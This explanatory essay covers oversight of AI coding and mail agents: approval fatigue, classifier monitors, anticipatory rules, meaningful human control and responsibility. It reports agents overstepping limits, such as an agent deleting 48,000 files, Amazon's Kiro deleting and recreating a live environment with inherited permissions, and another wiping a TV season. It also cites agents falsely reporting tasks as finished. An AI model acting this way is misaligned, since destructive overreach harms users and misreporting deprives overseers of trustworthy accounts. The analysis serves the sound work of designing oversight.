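An AI agent, which plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, may finish before its user knows there is anything to check, whereas a doctor can look at an X-ray before signing the report. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported an allegation from September 2026 that the coding agent Claude Code had destroyed a developer's work at that speed. That would be about 466 files a second, so someone who took five seconds to notice and stop the agent would have lost over 2,000.

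Slower agents can also do harm that nobody would find by looking at a single step.

### The secretary agent

Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a research group leader's mail. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs the leader's attention. It gets through dozens of items an hour.

A leader who approves every action may save no time by using the agent. If the agent handles 40 pieces of mail an hour and a proper check takes a minute and a half, checking takes up the whole hour. Quicker checks would save time, but they would be too hasty to be of much use.

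The leader could instead read a weekly summary. Baum and colleagues think this would miss harms that build up over many steps. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, while journalists and collaborators book ahead, so the agent mostly turns away students. The same can happen with an unpublished manuscript. Each recipient had a reason to ask for it, but after half a dozen forwards, confidential work is circulating widely.

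In a hypothetical week, 100 people ask for a meeting, 20 of them students, and the agent declines 14 of the students and 16 of the others. A summary saying "30 of 100 requests declined" would look normal, but a breakdown by type of person would show that the agent turned away 70% of the students and 20% of everyone else. A summary can reveal this kind of harm only if somebody has decided beforehand to count students separately. Even then, a summary on Friday comes too late for a student who needed help on Tuesday.

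### What users do with approval requests

For a long time, Claude Code asked its users for approval before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and that the repeated requests led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. By August 2026, users were approving 97%, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the overall plans that the agent showed them.

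Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, Anthropic replaced one approval request with an obviously dangerous command, which had no real effect if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 requests.

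Anthropic also gave the commands to a classifier, a second AI model that checks what the agent is about to do. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%) and missed 116. The testers caught only 6 of those 116, according to *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏* on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). A human check after the classifier would therefore have caught about 5% of the remaining dangerous commands.

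This was a company's study of its own product, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own files. It also covered only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. The result would be less impressive if this classifier also blocked many harmless commands. Even with these limitations, the testers do not seem to have been a safeguard.

In real sessions that Anthropic's safety checks had flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users could choose between the two, so they may have used them for different kinds of work.

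Anthropic made the classifier the default in August, as it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Its user guide, *Choose a permission mode*, says the classifier "reviews actions instead of you".

Many experienced users had already stopped approving each step, changing from what Baum and Laux call a gate into what they call a switch. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* summarises an Anthropic study from earlier in 2026. According to the AI wiki jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for new users.

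This could be sensible supervision if users step in when something looks wrong, but it only works if they are watching and any harm unfolds slowly enough to stop. The longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, and few people will watch a screen for that long in case something happens.

### Meaningful human control

If people can't approve every step, we need another account of what it means to control an agent. Baum and colleagues use the concept of *meaningful human control*, which the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven analysed in 2018. It has two conditions:

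- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour changes with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If those reasons had been different, the system would have acted differently.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and is in a position to answer for it morally.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the agent, so the leader of the research group could have meaningful control over it while asleep. A tester who approved a dangerous command without reading it was able to reject the command but had no meaningful control, because the agent's action didn't depend on any reason the tester had.

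It matters whether a system tracks a person's long-range reasons as well as the immediate ones. In an example from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, a self-driving car responds well to immediate reasons, such as the need to slow down or let a pedestrian cross. The driver also has a long-range plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The car could handle every situation on the road correctly and still fail to track that plan, perhaps by choosing a fast route over an icy pass. The secretary agent makes the same kind of mistake when it handles each time slot correctly but ignores the leader's commitment to teaching students.

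Baum and colleagues add that the reasons must be ones the person ought to act on. A leader who finds students tedious might welcome an agent that turns them away. On this view, the agent would still not be under meaningful human control, because leaders owe time to the students they supervise.

This is a strange use of the word "control", since the agent would be doing exactly what its user wanted. It seems clearer to say that the leader controls the agent and uses it badly. That also makes it easier to see whom the students should complain to.

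### Rules first, inspection afterwards

Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory oversight", in which people set the rules before the agent starts, let it work, and then inspect what it did and revise the rules. This moves the effort from monitoring to planning, teaching and learning, three of Sheridan's other functions.

The rules have four kinds of content. For the secretary agent, they might include:

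- **Purposes:** answer routine mail and keep the calendar in order. If a student and a journalist want the same slot, the student gets it.
- **Limits:** never forward an unpublished manuscript, and never agree to an interview.
- **Considerations:** reasons to weigh when no rule settles the case, such as the duty to look after students or the group's reputation.
- **Escalation conditions:** ask the leader if a request is unlike any before, or before declining a third student in one week.

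A human secretary would need less of this. New employees learn what matters from the people around them, and a manager can ask whether they understand why something is important. Baum and colleagues think neither method is reliable with an AI agent. Current models can explain very well why students matter, but that doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on the explanation when it is handling its fortieth message in an hour.

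Baum and colleagues list three ways to make an agent follow rules: training, restrictions inside the agent's software, and barriers outside it. A mail server that refuses to send anything from the folder of unpublished papers is an outside barrier. Such a barrier is probably the best way to enforce a definite limit, because it works whether or not the agent has understood the rule. But it can't enforce a rule that requires judgment, such as "take teaching seriously".

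Nobody can write complete rules for an agent, because new facts can change what a reason supports. The leader may tell the agent to decline interview requests from strangers, and then a request comes from a journalist who is also an old collaborator. Inspecting the agent's decisions therefore matters, and it can also help leaders learn what they care about. A leader might not think to protect students' time until they see in a week's log that students are losing out. The leader could review single decisions every evening and patterns every month.

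Under this scheme, people still decide whether to approve actions that meet an escalation condition. They are likely to pay more attention to a few important questions than to hundreds of trivial ones. The 39% rejection rate for plans is consistent with this, although users may reject a plan only because they want something different.

The scheme also requires software that can represent reasons with exceptions, keep records that people can read, and apply rule changes promptly. Baum and colleagues think current agents don't fully meet these requirements and that, if so, organisations should postpone high-risk uses that depend on these capabilities. A mail agent with tight limits could reasonably go ahead, but one that orders drugs for a hospital might have to wait.

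### Four failures and who answers for them

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which this kind of oversight can fail. The examples here are partly theirs:

| Failure | Secretary example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the rules are incomplete or unsuitable | The leader never wrote that students come before journalists | The leader |
| Translation: the software doesn't put the rules into a form the agent can use | The leader wrote it, but the software can only store a list of blocked senders | The provider |
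| Compliance: the agent doesn't follow the rules | The agent sends out a manuscript despite a clear ban | The provider |
| Inspection: nobody compares the agent's actions with the rules | The leader never opens the log, or the log is a million lines long | The leader for not looking, the provider for an unreadable log |

This is more useful than asking whether the user or the AI made the mistake, because each failure has its own remedy. But people will disagree about which failure occurred. If the leader writes "protect confidential work" and the agent sends a draft to a co-author's assistant, the provider will call the rule vague, and the leader will say anybody would have understood it.

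One way to decide whether the leader or the provider is to blame would be to give ten human secretaries the same rule and the same message. If nine hold the draft back, the rule was clear enough, and the provider should answer for the failure. If half send it, the leader should have written a better rule.

The scheme also covers only one person supervising agents in one setting. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a single agent may combine a model, plug-ins, a memory and smaller agents from several suppliers. "The provider" could then be five companies, each holding part of the log.

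### Answering for harm without being at fault

A confidential draft can leak through a new kind of exchange even when the rules are sensible, the agent follows them, and the leader reads the log every week. Nobody then meets the usual conditions for blame, so some philosophers would see a responsibility gap.

Baum and colleagues fill it with the lorry driver's kind of answerability, which Kiener calls *strict moral answerability* by analogy with strict liability in law. A person can be answerable in this way without being at fault, as long as they had an earlier chance to take precautions. The leader had that chance when writing and revising the rules, and so owes an explanation even though the rules were good.

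The people who can demand the explanation are those the leader's role included protecting, such as the collaborator whose draft leaked or a student who lost out. The leader may be able to offer a justification or an excuse, or show that the harm lay outside the role or that the agent didn't cause it. Otherwise, the leader should acknowledge what happened or apologise. It isn't enough to say that nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. If the software was also at fault, the provider owes a full explanation too.

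This kind of responsibility is easy to accept because it requires so little. Nearly everyone who uses an agent could have taken some precaution, if only by not using it. So the principle nearly amounts to a rule that people who choose to use an agent must explain what it does, which seems right. But the collaborator will find little comfort in hearing "my rules were reasonable and I don't know why it happened," and Baum and colleagues leave the question of compensation open.

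Moral luck makes blame harder to assign. Two leaders might copy the same rules from a colleague and inspect their logs equally carefully, but only one receives an odd request that exposes a gap in the rules and causes a leak. That leader has to explain the leak, although the other was no more careful.

Baum and colleagues accept that luck remains, but argue that it doesn't turn a gap in the rules into a fault, because someone who couldn't reasonably have foreseen the gap has an excuse. This defence works if people keep explaining a failure separate from blaming someone for it. In practice, the unlucky leader may have to explain the leak to a dean who decides on promotions, and by then the gap will look obvious. A university could make this fairer by reviewing both leaders' rules. If it finds nothing to criticise in the lucky leader's rules, it has no reason to criticise the same rules in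 the unlucky leader's case.

### The AWS outage

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a 13-hour outage of a service that customers use to manage their costs. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that engineers had let Kiro make some changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

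The AI coding assistant tied to an AWS outage normally needed two people's approval before its changes took effect, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026). But it had inherited its operator's permissions, and a configuration error gave it more access than intended.

Amazon called the events "user error, not AI error", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon told Engadget, for *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), that such incidents can happen with any developer tool. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. However, a senior AWS employee described at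 least two outages and said that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, according to The Decoder.

Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, as Amazon says, but the permissions Kiro had only made it possible. An engineer with the same access would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system to repair it. If Kiro had chosen a different repair, there might have been no outage, so "user error" is at best half the explanation.

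If an outside company had used Kiro, calling the failure "user error" would have moved responsibility from Amazon to that company. But Amazon made the agent, ran the system and employed the engineers, so it has to answer for the failure either way, and calling it user error mostly shifts blame from the company to its staff.

The four failures help to show what an investigator would need to know:

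- **Specification:** did the team choose such wide permissions, or fail to think about them?
- **Translation:** did the team set narrower limits that the software then ignored, because the agent inherited its operator's access?
- **Compliance:** did anybody tell the agent not to delete live systems? If so, it broke a rule.
- **Inspection:** did earlier logs show the agent working with too much access, and did anyone read them?

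From the press reports, a failure of specification or translation seems most likely. Outsiders can't be sure, because AWS never published its internal report.

Whether the engineers deserve blame depends on what they knew about the agent's access and how free they were to work without the agent. According to the Financial Times, Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked how many did. That target didn't force anyone to run an agent on a live system, but it makes the engineers' choice look less like a purely personal mistake. The managers who pushed for more use could have required peer review at the same time, but they introduced it, along with more training, only after the outage.

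Those remedies are sensible, because reviewing a rare and dangerous change beforehand is very different from approving every command. They also suggest that Amazon saw something to fix in its own procedures, whatever it said in public about users.

A later dispute concerned a wider "trend of incidents" at Amazon. Internal documents first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but that reference was removed before a meeting about the incidents, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon said that only one incident involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. The removal may have corrected a mistake, but people can't give a reliable account of an accident if the record changes without explanation, so an organisation should keep every version.

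### Control on paper

People can easily mistake rules, logs and inspection dates for control. Gaube and colleagues regard this illusion of control as the most serious result of badly designed oversight. Baum and colleagues admit that their scheme could become "oversight theatre", and claim only that it makes the illusion easier to spot.

The tracking condition suggests a simple test. The leader could ban the agent from forwarding manuscripts, then email it from an unfamiliar address to ask for one. Next, the leader could lift the ban for one harmless document and request that document the same way. If the agent does the same thing both times, the rule has no effect, even if it is well documented.

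Inspection needs a similar check, because an agent's own report may be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported completing tasks they hadn't completed. The leader should therefore look at what the mail server sent, not just the agent's account of it. Frontier models in general are becoming harder to monitor, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

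### Users who can't write good rules

The leader of a research group is unusually well placed to write rules, having definite duties and plenty of practice in explaining them. The Claude Code data on other users are less encouraging. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written rules about which commands could run without approval. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed anything that ran through a general programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

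Published accounts differ on whether these percentages cover all active users or only those who wrote rules, so somewhere between a quarter and a half of all active users had given the agent almost unlimited permission. Most of them were presumably used to working with code. People who want an agent to shop or answer mail may well be worse at limiting its permissions.

Someone who has clicked "approve" fifty times has a strong motive to write a broad rule, because it stops the most questions. Ignorance may therefore not be the main reason people write such rules. Better training would not remove the motive, but asking fewer and more important questions might.

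Providers could also supply good rules from the start, as Baum and colleagues allow. This would shift some responsibility for bad rules to providers. A provider that knows most people will keep its default settings has in effect written their rules, so it should answer for a default that lets an agent delete everything. Users would still answer for things only they could have known, such as which manuscript was confidential. The AI Act gives little help in drawing this line because, as Nannini and colleagues note, it doesn't define "agent".

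Some precautions, such as keeping backups, require little skill in writing rules. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent with access to a production server that had reportedly wiped a finished season. With a recent copy that the agent can't reach, the user could restore the work and lose only time. A backup can't undo the harm from a leaked manuscript or a neglected student. To prevent harms that nobody can undo, the user needs either a barrier that stops the agent or a person who decides before it acts.
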